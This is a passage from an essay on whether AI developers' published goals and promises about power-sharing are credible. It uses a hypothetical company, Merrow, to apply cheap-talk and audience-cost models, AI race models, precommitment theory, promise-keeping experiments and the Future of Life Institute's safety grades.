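A statement is cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it or breaking it. It can still be informative. If two friends are trying to meet and one says "I'm at the north gate", the other should believe it, because both want the same thing. A used-car dealer who says "This one runs beautifully" deserves less trust, because the dealer wants to sell the car whether or not it does.

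Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modeled the cases between these extremes. In their model, a speaker knows something that a listener doesn't, and the listener takes an action that affects them both. The speaker reveals only a range in which the truth lies, and the listener can learn more when their preferences are more similar.

Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course slides, gives a version that is easy to calculate. Applied to Merrow, it might go like this. Merrow knows how much freedom from regulation its plans deserve, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the regulator considers every value equally likely. The regulator wants to grant exactly the amount deserved, while Merrow always wants b more. If the regulator believed exact figures, Merrow would exaggerate, so exact figures aren't credible. Merrow can still say which of several ranges it falls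 in, provided the boundaries between the ranges satisfy:

next boundary = 2 × current boundary − previous boundary + 4b

With two ranges, the boundary is at 0.5 − 2b. If b is 0.1, Merrow can credibly say only whether it deserves more or less than 0.3. If b falls to 0.05, it can distinguish three ranges. If b is 0.25 or more, the regulator learns nothing from what Merrow says.

Adding precise words to a statement doesn't make it more informative if the company faces no penalty for lying and its goals are very different from its readers'. A statement is even less informative when the speaker wants the same reaction whatever the truth is. A developer that plans to share power and one that plans to seize it would both want the public's trust, so both will say they plan to share it.

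Rankings can be more revealing than praise. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who wants a sale but doesn't care which one the customer buys. The seller can therefore credibly say which good is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Merrow could similarly say whether it would rather give up its ceiling on AI's abilities or its limit on shares of computing power. Readers would have some reason to believe the answer if neither choice was likely to win Merrow more support.

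*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk, which a speaker can falsify without penalty, to verifiable information, which a speaker can withhold but not falsify. Much communication falls between the two. Merrow's hopes for 2045 are close to cheap talk and will remain so unless somebody attaches a heavy penalty to abandoning them.

### Making a breach expensive

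Political leaders often try to make their own promises harder to break. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, which is the penalty a speaker suffers when an audience sees them break a public commitment. This cost rises as the public confrontation continues. Because bluffing is dangerous, each side learns something about what the other wants. The side with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down, so Fearon expected democracies to signal their intentions more clearly than authoritarian states.

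A company's audience includes its staff, customers, investors and regulators. By Fearon's logic, a company whose engineers can easily leave for a rival should be able to make more believable promises than one whose founder controls the votes and whose customers cannot switch to a competitor.

Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes tying one's hands, which hurts a leader only if he or she breaks the commitment, from sinking costs, such as paying to mobilize troops, which costs the same whatever happens later. In his model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. Leaders in the model also never bluff, which Fearon recognized as a puzzle because real leaders sometimes do.

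Whether a promise to keep to an end-state will hold depends on a similar calculation. Let p be the chance that people recognize a breach, C the cost to the company if they do, and G what the company gains from the breach. A purely calculating company keeps its promise when:

p × C > G

Suppose that a company, Merrow, would gain 100 from breaking a promise but lose 150 if people recognized the breach. If the promise is specific, people recognize the breach 90 percent of the time, so the expected loss is 0.9 × 150 = 135 and Merrow keeps its word. If the promise is vague, people recognize the same breach only 30 percent of the time, so the expected loss is 45 and Merrow breaks the promise.

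If AI became so powerful that Merrow would gain 1,000 by breaking its promise, the specific promise would fail too, because the expected cost of breaking it would still be 135. Even if everyone were certain to notice, Merrow would lose only 150. The specific promise would hold only if C rose above 1,111.

These numbers are invented, and real directors don't only calculate. Many would feel bad about breaking their word even if nobody noticed. If that discomfort were worth 60, the vague promise would hold when the gain was 100, because 45 + 60 = 105, but not when the gain was 1,000. Vague wording also makes it easier for people to persuade themselves that they haven't broken a promise, so it probably reduces their discomfort as well as their chance of being caught.

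*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines the problem of a growing prize for countries, asking how the United States could convince its adversaries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One difficulty, which the paper calls the "power shift" problem, is that the gains from aggression may dwarf ordinary audience costs, and a country with overwhelming power may hardly care what others think of it. In the Merrow example, G rises and C falls at the same time, since customers can't punish a company they depend on for everything.

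Another difficulty is "type shift", in which the people in charge may change, or the same people may want different things once domination comes within reach. An honest promise by today's directors therefore reveals only a little about what their successors will want.

Sunk costs don't help much with either problem. An aggressive country would willingly take losses to look restrained, and it has even more to gain than a restrained one if its rivals leave it alone while it builds up its power. The same reasoning applies to a developer that accepts a costly pause because it expects to control superintelligence later.

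Patell and Guest therefore consider costs that a country could recover by keeping its commitment. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a place it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it broke its commitment, the hosts could seize or destroy the chips. The chips might also become more valuable as AI improved, so C might keep up with G. But an aggressive country might recover the chips by force, and a large enough deposit might be politically impossible.

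The most ambitious option is to make a breach impossible, for instance by building AI that refuses to help with one. Outsiders would then have to check that the AI really refuses, that no secret system exists without the restriction, and that each generation of AI builds the restriction into the next. This technique could also cause lock-in.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful when adversaries are unsure whether anyone will gain overwhelming power. Imperfect reassurance can then be enough, as long as it keeps adversaries from attacking until the situation changes. Companies could use the same period to accept constraints. While G is still around 100, Merrow could give an outside inspectorate access to its data centers, or place some of its chips under the legislature's control, and these arrangements might still restrain it when G reaches 1,000. A promise to do either later would be much weaker.

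Binding commitments can also do harm. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) found that countries with higher audience costs start more disputes because their opponents, expecting them to stand firm, back down. A developer that publicly staked its reputation on reaching superintelligence first might hope to deter competitors, but would find it harder to stop when stopping was wise.

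### Rivals who learn each other's abilities

A promise to be careful may also fail because a rival is catching up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this pressure as a race between several teams to build a transformative AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

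A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the "enmity" between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When n teams know nobody's capability, including their own, and each does the best it can given what the others do, the risk of disaster is:

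1 − μ / (e × n)

The risk is zero if μ is at least e × n. More teams and more enmity make things worse, while a larger μ helps because skill then matters more than cutting corners. The paper has similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everybody's. With two teams and μ = 0.5, the formulas give these risks:

| What each team knows | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
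|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 75% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 83% | 78% |
| Everyone's capability | 83% | 67% |

Information makes the race more dangerous here, because a team that knows it is just ahead of a rival knows that a little more caution could make it lose. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were also more inclined to choose unsafe development.

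The information in the model is about the teams' capability, not their aims, so this result does not bear directly on publishing end-states, although critics of openness could cite it against doing so. In the model, all the teams already know how much they dislike the thought of one another winning. The result about enmity, e, is more relevant because lowering e reduces the risk in every row, and Armstrong and colleagues name agreement on common aims as one way to lower it.

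Even information about capability isn't always harmful. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. In Armstrong's model, by contrast, teams choose their safety level only once, so they can't use what they learn to reward a rival's restraint.

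### Promises that rivals can enforce

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models races in which developers can make promises to one another. Pairs of developers repeatedly choose between safe work, which is slower and costs more, and unsafe work, which may end in a disaster that wipes out the unsafe developer's gains. Developers tend to copy whoever is doing better.

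If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast as safe work, the formulas in the paper divide races into three kinds by their risk of disaster. When the risk is below about 33 percent, the group does better overall with unsafe work. Above about 78 percent, safe work spreads without any help. In between, everyone would be better off if all worked safely, but unsafe work spreads anyway.

Han and colleagues then let developers agree in advance to work safely. If one broke the agreement, its partner or an outside institution could slow it down, but developers that refused to promise faced no penalty. In the middle range, these agreements made unsafe work less common, and the most successful strategy was to work safely with others who had promised, punish those who cheated, and take risks when a partner refused to promise. Where the risk was low, developers could decline to promise and keep taking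 risks. Penalizing every unsafe developer, by contrast, sometimes discouraged risk-taking that benefited the group.

However, some developers promised safety and then cheated when punishment harmed the cheater too little relative to what the punisher gave up. This fits the earlier formula, because a weak punishment means a small C.

The model probably makes voluntary promises look easier to enforce than they would be among the leading AI developers. In the model, each developer can always see whether its partner worked safely in the last round, and an unsafe developer's disaster doesn't destroy its careful rival. The population learns over many races, whereas there may be only one race to superintelligence. Rivals would also find an end-state harder to monitor than a safety procedure.

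### Rivals who learn each other's aims

If teams have to guess each other's enmity, Armstrong's model can show when publishing aims should calm a race. In an example with two developers and μ = 0.5, each thinks the other's victory is equally likely to be fairly tolerable (e = 0.4) or nearly as bad as a disaster (e = 0.8). Both act on the average of 0.6, so the risk of disaster is about 58 percent. The risk falls to about 38 percent if they learn that the true figure is 0.4, and rises to about 69 percent if they learn that it is 0.8.

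So learning a rival's aim should calm the race if the aim is better than competitors expected, and intensify it if the aim is worse. A developer that wants to share control with its competitors, but expects them to suspect it of planning world domination, has a lot to gain from publishing. If competitors had wrongly assumed that its plans were harmless, publishing will alarm them. In this example, the risk is already zero when e is 0.25 or lower, so new information about aims can't reduce it further.

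Competitors also have to believe the statement. A hostile developer would claim the tolerable aim too, and if everyone expected this, both developers would keep guessing 0.6. Promises that require a sacrifice or can be enforced are therefore better at slowing a race than statements of good intent. In its 2018 charter, for example, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. If rivals believed such a promise, they would have less reason to fear losing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on Armstrong's model to study a different promise, in which developers agree in advance to share extraordinary profits. That should make losing less bad for whoever receives a share.

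Reassurance may be useless if each developer wants to race whatever the other does. Say Merrow gets 3 if it and its rival both slow down, 4 if only the rival slows down, 1 if both race, and 0 if only Merrow slows down. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and racing is always better for Merrow. Even if the rival convincingly promised to slow down, Merrow would still race, with a better chance of winning. But suppose racing past a careful rival is worth only 2, because a rushed system could go badly wrong. Merrow would then slow down if it trusted its rival to do the same, so a believable promise could change what both of them do.

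*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that supporters of racing underestimate the risks, may overestimate the benefits, and overlook that racing makes opponents more likely to race. I think this is the more plausible view of superintelligence if rushing creates a serious risk of disaster for everyone, including the winner. But the developers' own beliefs are what matter for publishing, and an executive who thinks the danger is exaggerated may see a prisoner's dilemma.

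Rivals may also read a statement of aims for clues about the developer's capability, as they might with Merrow's ceiling. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) studies a laboratory that warns the public about a danger it has found in its own AI. The warning helps defenders, but a rival may infer that the laboratory has made progress and speed up to catch it. If the lead looks too large to close, the warning discourages the rival instead. Ding cites OpenAI's account of starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematics problem, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere.

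If Merrow suddenly added detailed rules for AI that runs governments, competitors might similarly conclude that it expected to have such AI soon. In Ding's model, advanced laboratories have more to lose when a rival speeds up, so they stay silent more often. The developers whose aims matter most may therefore be the most reluctant to publish them. Merrow could reduce the danger of alerting competitors by publishing before it had made the relevant progress, or by describing who should hold power without saying when it expected the question to arise.

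Promises to stop also raise a problem of timing. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models two firms that each worry the other may never stop. One can stop first and wait for the other to follow, or both can stop on a date they know in advance. When the firms can monitor each other faster, stopping first requires less trust, because the other firm can respond sooner. But stopping on a common date requires more trust, because each firm is more inclined to wait and check that the other has stopped. So if Merrow and its rival announced a shared date, better monitoring might lead both to carry on for a few more weeks. Monitoring would help more if one of them had promised to stop first.

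### Ulysses and the rowers

The usual image for precommitment, or binding oneself against a later temptation, comes from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore his pleas. Jon Elster made this a standard example of rational self-control. His *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (2003) discusses the traditional view of precommitment as a decision made calmly to prevent one made in passion later. Merrow's directors might likewise give outsiders control over some of its chips today because they don't trust themselves to behave well with a superintelligence within reach.

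Elster became more doubtful about applying the Ulysses image to politics. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he credits the historian Jens Arup Seip with changing his view of constitutions. Seip had told him, "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster thought this too stark, but closer to the truth than the idea that constitutions are essentially self-binding. He pointed out that Ulysses also constrained his rowers, by putting wax in their ears.

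Merrow's one-fifth limit applies to every company and state. If Merrow has a tenth of the relevant computing power and its largest competitor has a third, the limit already binds the competitor but would bind Merrow only if Merrow doubled its share. The limit may still be a good idea, but Merrow can't present it purely as self-restraint.

In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks graduate students how the shipmates know whether to trust the Ulysses who told them to tie him up or the one who begs to be untied. Homer's readers know that the second is under a spell. But if Merrow's directors ask in 2035 to be free of the limit, they may have been tempted by power, or they may have learned that the limit is dangerous.

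The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron pressed this objection further in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). He imagined a woman torn between religious views who settles on one, locks up her theology library and tells a friend never to return the key. Later her doubts return and she asks for the key. She has thought about the question again and isn't drunk or bewitched, so a friend who refuses her is siding with one of her considered opinions against another.

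Waldron thought constitutional limits on what a majority may decide were often unlike Ulysses having himself tied to the mast. Citizens disagree in good faith about rights, both when they adopt a constitution and afterward, so those who bind the future are partly imposing their opinion on people who disagree. Suppose Merrow's directors vote five to four for a permanent ceiling on AI's abilities and persuade governments to enforce it. The ceiling would bind the four directors who voted against it and patients who might have wanted more capable AI, though none of them agreed to it.

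In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, Holmes (1988) defends constitutions against the charge that they let the dead rule the living. He argues that inherited rules can protect the procedures people need to deliberate democratically. A rule requiring elections every four years takes one choice away from voters but protects many others.

This defense works better for some parts of Merrow's draft than for others. Keeping decisions about war with elected governments and publishing figures on computing power should help later generations decide for themselves, but a permanent ceiling on AI would settle a question for them. *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (2009) borrows the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's test that citizens of a self-governing community must "rule their officials, in the final analysis, rather than vice versa". An end-state that left citizens unable to overrule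 the developer or the inspectorate would fail this test even if its founders had excellent motives.

Organizations may also refuse to tie their hands. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) argues that states have mostly avoided doing so, contrary to a popular view of the Cold War, because they fear being dragged into the wrong war. A developer has a similar fear of being forced to pause while a reckless competitor carries on. Companies aren't states, but if they reason the same way, their promises will tend to contain exceptions, which deserve as much attention as the promises themselves.

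### Fixed goals and rules for changing them

Commitment helps an organization resist temptation but leaves it less flexibility to correct its mistakes. Which effect matters more depends on how likely temptation and mistakes are, and how much damage each would do.

Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that Merrow's future leaders will want to abandon its goal for bad reasons, which would do 200 units of harm, and a 20 percent chance that the goal will turn out to be wrong, in which case keeping it would do 500 units of harm. If Merrow can change its goal whenever it likes, the expected harm is 0.3 × 200 = 60. If it can never change the goal, the expected harm is 0.2 × 500 = 100. On these numbers, it is better not to bind Merrow at all.

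Merrow could instead publish a rule for changing the goal, such as requiring an outside panel to approve any change. If the panel blocks 80 percent of the bad changes and approves 90 percent of the good ones, the expected harm is 0.3 × 0.2 × 200 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 500 = 12 + 10 = 22. This is much better than either extreme, but it depends on the panel's judgment. If the panel blocked half of the bad changes and half of the good ones, the expected harm would be 80, which is worse than leaving Merrow free.

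Such a rule is compatible with Kydland and Prescott's case against discretion. They allowed for rules that respond to events, as long as people know beforehand how the response will depend on the events. Patents are their example of a sensible compromise. Once an invention exists, society would gain by letting everyone copy it, but without protection fewer people would invent things. Governments therefore protect inventions for a limited period. Merrow could similarly fix its one-fifth limit until 2032 and require a new decision after that.

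"We will update our goals as we learn more" is not a rule of this kind, because it lets Merrow decide what counts as learning. Besides requiring public notice and outside approval, a useful rule would specify what evidence could justify a change and what happens if the people judging that evidence disagree. The rule should also be at least as hard to change as the goal it protects. Otherwise, a new owner who wanted to drop the one-fifth limit could abolish the panel first and then the limit.

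Emergencies are the hardest case. A six-month notice period would give people time to object to a rash decision, but if a competitor seemed to be two months away from superintelligence, Merrow's directors would say they couldn't wait. They might be right, but they would say the same thing if they were looking for an excuse. The rule should therefore define an emergency in advance and leave it to someone outside Merrow to declare one.

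## Experiments on publicly declared goals and promises

Whether Merrow keeps its word in 2035 will depend partly on how its directors feel about breaking it and how outsiders react. The models of commitment assume answers to both questions, but researchers have studied them in experiments, mostly with university students and survey respondents. They have also tested whether announcing a goal makes people work harder for it or lets them relax, an effect the models leave out.

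### Telling other people about a goal

*When Intentions Go Public* (Gollwitzer, Sheeran and colleagues, 2009) found that students acted less on their goals once somebody else knew about them. In the first of four studies, 49 psychology students in Germany wrote down their two most important study plans for the coming week. The experimenter read some students' plans and told the others that the page had been included in the questionnaire by mistake and would be thrown away. A week later, students whose plans had stayed private reported acting on them on an average of 2.7 days, compared with 1.9 days for students whose plans had been read. The gap between the groups was 0.60 times the typical spread among students (d = 0.60). By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

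Two further studies measured how long students worked. Thirty law students who said they intended to make the best use of educational opportunities had 45 minutes to work on legal cases, plus time to finish their last one. They worked for 41.5 minutes if the experimenter had looked at their answer and 45.7 minutes if not. The effect size was very large (1.10), but only because nearly everyone worked close to the limit. Aspiring clinical psychologists watched a therapy video for 29.5 minutes if the experimenter had noticed their intention to study such videos and 34.2 minutes if not (d = 0.68). The gap was 11 minutes among the most committed, though that comparison included only 13 students. Students with weak commitment or other career plans showed almost no difference.

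Gollwitzer and colleagues think recognition can substitute for achievement when a goal is part of someone's identity. A student who wants to be a lawyer can feel more like one by reading law journals, but also by having people know she plans to read them. In the paper's last study, 24 law students rated how much they felt like a jurist by marking a point on a line beneath small to large pictures of a German supreme court judge. Students who had just told a group their plans placed themselves nearer the large picture than those who had kept their plans private.

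Merrow's staff could react similarly. After publishing a description of a fair and safe future, they might feel they already work for the responsible developer and push less hard for the inconvenient parts of that future.

A much larger body of evidence suggests the opposite. *Unique Effects of Goal Setting on Behavior Change* (Epton, Currie and Armitage, 2017) combined 384 tests from 141 papers, covering 16,523 people. Researchers had randomly assigned people to do a task with or without a goal. Goals helped a little (d = 0.34), enough for the average person with a goal to do better than about 63 percent of those without. The effect was about 0.4 larger when people set their goals publicly, 0.5 larger for group goals, and 0.6 larger when somebody else monitored the behavior or results without giving feedback.

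Those last comparisons are weaker evidence than the overall result because they compare different studies with one another. The studies with public goals may also have used different tasks or more enthusiastic participants. Only 22 tests involved that kind of monitoring. Gollwitzer and colleagues, by contrast, randomly assigned publicity itself, but their four studies included only 168 students in total.

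Both results could be right, because the studies involved different kinds of goals. About half of the tests in the larger analysis involved cognitive tasks, such as completing a maze in a set number of moves, which few people consider part of their identity. The German students' plans concerned the professions they hoped to join, and some were too vague to check, such as taking reading assignments more seriously. Gollwitzer and colleagues suggest that the harm might disappear if people felt more accountable, or if their plans included standards that an audience could check.

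*Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?* (Harkin et al., 2016) also found that monitoring progress helped more when people reported their results or made them public. For Merrow, this suggests that publishing yearly figures on computing power would do more than only publishing the one-fifth limit on the website. Signing a written contract may add little. Epton and colleagues found no clear benefit in 21 tests that compared having both a goal and a contract signed before a witness with having neither (d = 0.11, with a margin of error that included zero).

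The analysis is also relevant to the choice between Merrow's two drafts. In two-thirds of the tests, the comparison group had a vague goal, such as "do your best", and did worse than the group with a specific one. Even if Merrow's directors sincerely want to share power broadly, they may share less of it than if they had written down a number.

### Keeping a promise when nobody would know

In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) tested whether people keep promises that nobody can enforce. They paired students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, in a game that resembles hiring a contractor. If the client declines to hire, both get $5. If the client hires, the contractor can take $14 and leave the client with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die, in which case the client gets $12 unless it lands on 1. A client who gets nothing can't tell whether the contractor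 took the $14 or rolled a 1.

Without messages, 44 percent of contractors rolled the die. When contractors could first write to the client, 67 percent rolled, and the share of pairs that cooperated rose from 20 to 50 percent. Messages from clients to contractors made no significant difference. Across two versions of the game, 79 percent of contractors who promised to roll did so, compared with 33 percent of those who could have promised but didn't. That gap probably overstates the effect of promising, since honest people may be more willing to promise.

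Charness and Dufwenberg explain the results by guilt aversion, a dislike of letting down other people's expectations. Rolling costs the contractor $4, so a guilt-averse contractor rolls if:

γ × 10 × τ > 4

Here τ is the contractor's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how confident the client is that the contractor will roll. A roll is worth $10 to the client on average, so the contractor thinks the client expects to receive 10 × τ dollars. The contractor's sensitivity to guilt, γ, is the discomfort caused by each dollar of someone else's disappointment. If the contractor thinks the client is 80 percent confident, a γ above 0.5 is enough to make the contractor roll. At 40 percent, γ has to exceed 1. By this account, a promise works because it raises expectations, and nobody feels guilty about bluffing at poker because nobody expects honesty there. If the public came to regard AI companies' visions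 as advertising, the companies' directors might feel as little guilt about abandoning those visions.

The contractors might also have been trying to look good to the experimenters. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* describes a repeat of the experiment with a double-blind procedure to remove that motive, and the results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals.

*Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (Vanberg, 2008) found less support for the explanation based on expectations. In the experiment, 192 German students exchanged messages in pairs, and then one student in each pair faced the contractor's choice. Before choosing, half of these students were switched to a new partner and could read what someone else had told that partner. The new partners didn't know about the switch, so those who had received a promise had as much reason to expect a roll as anyone else who had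 received one.

Students who had promised their partner that they would roll did so 73 percent of the time. Those who had made a promise but were then switched to a partner who had received a promise from someone else rolled 54 percent of the time, and the rate was similar when the new partner had received no promise. Students cared about keeping their own word, but someone else's promise seems to have made no difference.

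This is a problem for published end-states, because the directors who publish them will eventually leave. A new director of Merrow would inherit the one-fifth limit much as a student inherited a stranger's promise. The comparison isn't exact, since new directors choose to join a company and speak for it, whereas the students never agreed to take over anyone's promise. Merrow could reduce the problem by asking each new director to make the commitment personally and in public. In *Broken Promises*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2008) found that a bare, ready-made promise was much less effective than messages people wrote themselves, so directors may feel less bound by a standard pledge than by one they write themselves.

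Ismayilov compared messages that reached the other player with messages that didn't. Among players who had made a promise, 59 percent acted in a trustworthy way if the message arrived and 39 percent if it didn't. Only 11 percent did so after writing an undelivered message without a promise, so even an undelivered promise seemed to matter, though kinder people may have been more likely to promise. The difference between 39 and 59 percent suggests that people are more likely to keep a commitment once those it concerns have received it, which is a modest argument for publishing goals rather than circulating them in a private memo.

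### How audiences react to a broken commitment

Political scientists have tested audience costs by asking people to judge an imaginary president. In the survey experiments in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007), a foreign country invades its neighbor, and the president either stays out from the start or threatens to intervene and then backs down. Respondents thought less of the president who made the empty threat, and the penalty was larger the further the president had escalated before backing down. Most respondents who disapproved objected to the president saying one thing and doing another.

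Many of the promises people want from AI developers are promises not to do something, such as train a model whose deception nobody can detect. *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) tested something closer to this. The study divided 2,226 people into six groups and varied whether the president had threatened to fight or promised to stay out, whether he then did the opposite, and whether he cited new information. Presidents lost support for breaking either commitment, but they lost less for entering a war they had promised to avoid than for abandoning a threat. If people judge companies in the same way, a developer that broke a promise of restraint would lose some support, though perhaps less than research on empty threats suggests.

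Citing new information reduced the penalty in both cases, as Levendusky and Horowitz (2012) had found for broken threats. Respondents even rewarded a president who abandoned a threat for this reason. *Is There a Trump Effect?* (Evers, Fisher and Schaaf, 2019) also found that presidents faced a smaller penalty if they justified backing down.

These results matter for companies that reserve the right to revise their principles, as OpenAI does. Audiences are right to forgive a company for changing its principles when it has learned something, since punishing every change would encourage leaders to stick with mistakes. But the president in the experiments only had to say that new information had prompted the change, and AI developers can nearly always say that truthfully because they learn something new about their models every week.

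An accepted excuse reduces the penalty for breaking a promise. In the earlier example, an expected loss of 135 deterred Merrow from breaking a specific promise to gain 100. If a good explanation halved that loss to 67.5, Merrow would break its promise. Stating in advance what evidence would be accepted would leave less room for excuses. The experiments didn't test companies that warn people beforehand that their principles may change. Such a warning could reduce the penalty further, or make people trust the original promise less.

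The penalty for breaking a commitment also has to be compared with the disadvantages of keeping it. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, criticized earlier work for omitting this comparison, and ran two large survey experiments that measured approval of the president after every outcome, including war. Merrow's directors would similarly weigh the anger of people who wanted a pause against that of investors who had watched a competitor overtake the company.

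Outside surveys, the penalty is much harder to find. In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) found "hardly any" evidence of it in real crises since 1945. One reason they give is that people care about their country's reputation and honor largely regardless of whether a leader has made an explicit threat. The surveys may also overstate how much people care about a broken commitment, because they describe one and immediately ask for an opinion. In real life, people have to notice the breach, remember the original promise and consider the breach more important than everything else the leader has done.

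However, leaders who expect a heavy penalty for backing down may avoid making clear threats, so the heaviest penalties would rarely appear in the historical record. This selection problem also applies to AI developers. If those that fear embarrassment publish only vague aims, people will rarely catch them breaking a specific one.

Snyder and Borghard found that when the public does punish a leader for abandoning a threat, it has usually favored a hard line already and pressed the leader to make the threat. By analogy, people would be most likely to punish Merrow for dropping its one-fifth limit if they had campaigned for the limit themselves, and few would defend a limit that the directors had come up with on their own.

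### Hypocrisy

Merrow's one-fifth limit also implies criticism of any company that exceeds it, so Merrow would look hypocritical if it exceeded the limit itself. *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers and colleagues, 2017) argues that people dislike hypocrites because their condemnation of others falsely signals that they behave well themselves. In the paper's four studies, condemning a wrong made a person seem moral, and did so more convincingly than directly claiming to behave well. People also judged hypocrites more harshly than outright liars. In one study, they thought less of someone who illegally downloaded music after condemning the practice than of someone who downloaded it and denied doing so.

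*We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*, a summary from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that participants were much kinder to hypocrites who admitted that they sometimes did the wrong they condemned. Participants thought these "honest hypocrites" were no worse than people who did the same thing and kept quiet.

Several AI developers are in roughly this position, since they warn about a race while taking part in it. A company that explains why it is racing should therefore attract less contempt than one that only criticizes its rivals. Dario Amodei, for example, has admitted that Anthropic's position near the front speeds up the field. Such candor makes a company easier to judge, but it can also become an easy way to avoid blame while continuing to race. Readers who value honesty could reward a well-written confession more than a change in behavior.

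### From students to companies

The contractors in the promise experiments gave up $4 to keep their word. A developer might have to give up billions of dollars or a lead in AI, and the results don't show how guilt grows with the temptation. Under Charness and Dufwenberg's formula, if the temptation becomes a thousand times larger while other people's expectations stay the same, a person must be a thousand times more sensitive to guilt to keep the promise.

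Companies also spread responsibility across many people. An engineer who feels guilty may have no say in the decision, and the chief executive can blame the board, the investors or competition from China. Epton and colleagues found larger effects for group goals, which is somewhat encouraging, but those groups were mostly doing short tasks together and had no shareholders who wanted them to do something else. In the promise games, players did not fall behind a rival by being honest.

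The goal-setting studies followed people for only about two weeks on average, and none established that the effects last beyond a year, while an end-state may concern the next twenty years. The breaches in the experiments were also unusually clear, since a contractor either rolled the die or didn't. If Merrow gradually redefined the terms of its limit, honest readers might disagree about whether it had broken its promise.

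The findings about specific goals and outside monitoring are most likely to apply to companies, because they don't depend on a director's conscience. Audiences will probably also forgive a company that gives a plausible excuse, although customers and investors may care less about consistency than voters do.

None of these experiments tested an AI company's statement of its aims. Researchers could do so fairly cheaply by giving some people Merrow's vague draft and others the specific one, then telling both groups that Merrow had sold most of its computing power to a single government. They could vary whether Merrow cited new evidence, and whether it had named that evidence beforehand. They would learn more by also measuring what people did next, such as whether engineers withdrew job applications or customers canceled subscriptions, because disapproval in a survey does not by itself harm Merrow.

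## Audits of whether organizations keep published promises

Researchers can compare what companies have promised with what they later did, which is useful because no experiment can make a company risk billions of dollars to keep its word. Nobody has made this comparison for an end-state statement, because no developer has published one specific enough to check. Auditors have examined narrower promises about safety, carbon emissions and the treatment of workers, and their results help show what Merrow should put in writing.

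### Grading AI developers

The broadest comparison of AI developers is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose summer edition came out in July. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies until June 3, using public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. They organized the evidence under 37 indicators in six subjects. Seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F in the subjects they knew best, weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+.

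The companies did worst on existential safety, which covers their preparations for controlling AI that matches or exceeds people. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a D+, and Google DeepMind got a D. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral, xAI and Z.ai got an F. In its summary, the institute describes the results more mildly, saying that no company exceeds a C-.

This subject includes several questions that an end-state statement would answer. The institute wants companies to explain how they would govern superintelligence or let society control it, how they would prevent insiders from using it to seize political power, and how they would distribute the benefits if AI replaced human workers. But these questions are only part of one of the four indicators. The other three cover safety research, support for outside researchers and the monitoring of AI inside the company. The reviewers found "no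 explicit safety strategy" even at the three leading companies, which scored higher mainly because of their research. A developer could therefore improve its grade without saying what kind of world it wants.

The reviewers also found that company leaders' reassuring messages often did not match what their companies did. They thought Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, sounded much more cooperative in public than Google was on policy. Elon Musk supported SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, while his company xAI was silent on most policy questions. OpenAI opposed SB 53, a later California bill, and changed its position on Illinois legislation within a month. The institute concluded that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

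That conclusion depends on the reviewers' judgment, since they didn't count how many statements each company had honored. A company can also oppose a safety bill because it thinks the bill is badly written. Still, the examples show that anyone who wants to know what a company is working toward should look at its lobbying as well as its chief executive's speeches.

The institute is an advocate as well as an auditor. It campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, and in February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. Its indicators include whether a company has endorsed the institute's own *Statement on Superintelligence* and whether the company answered the institute's survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several of the reviewers are prominent critics of the industry. Mistral told Axios that the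 method penalizes companies that release their model weights and let customers add their own safety controls.

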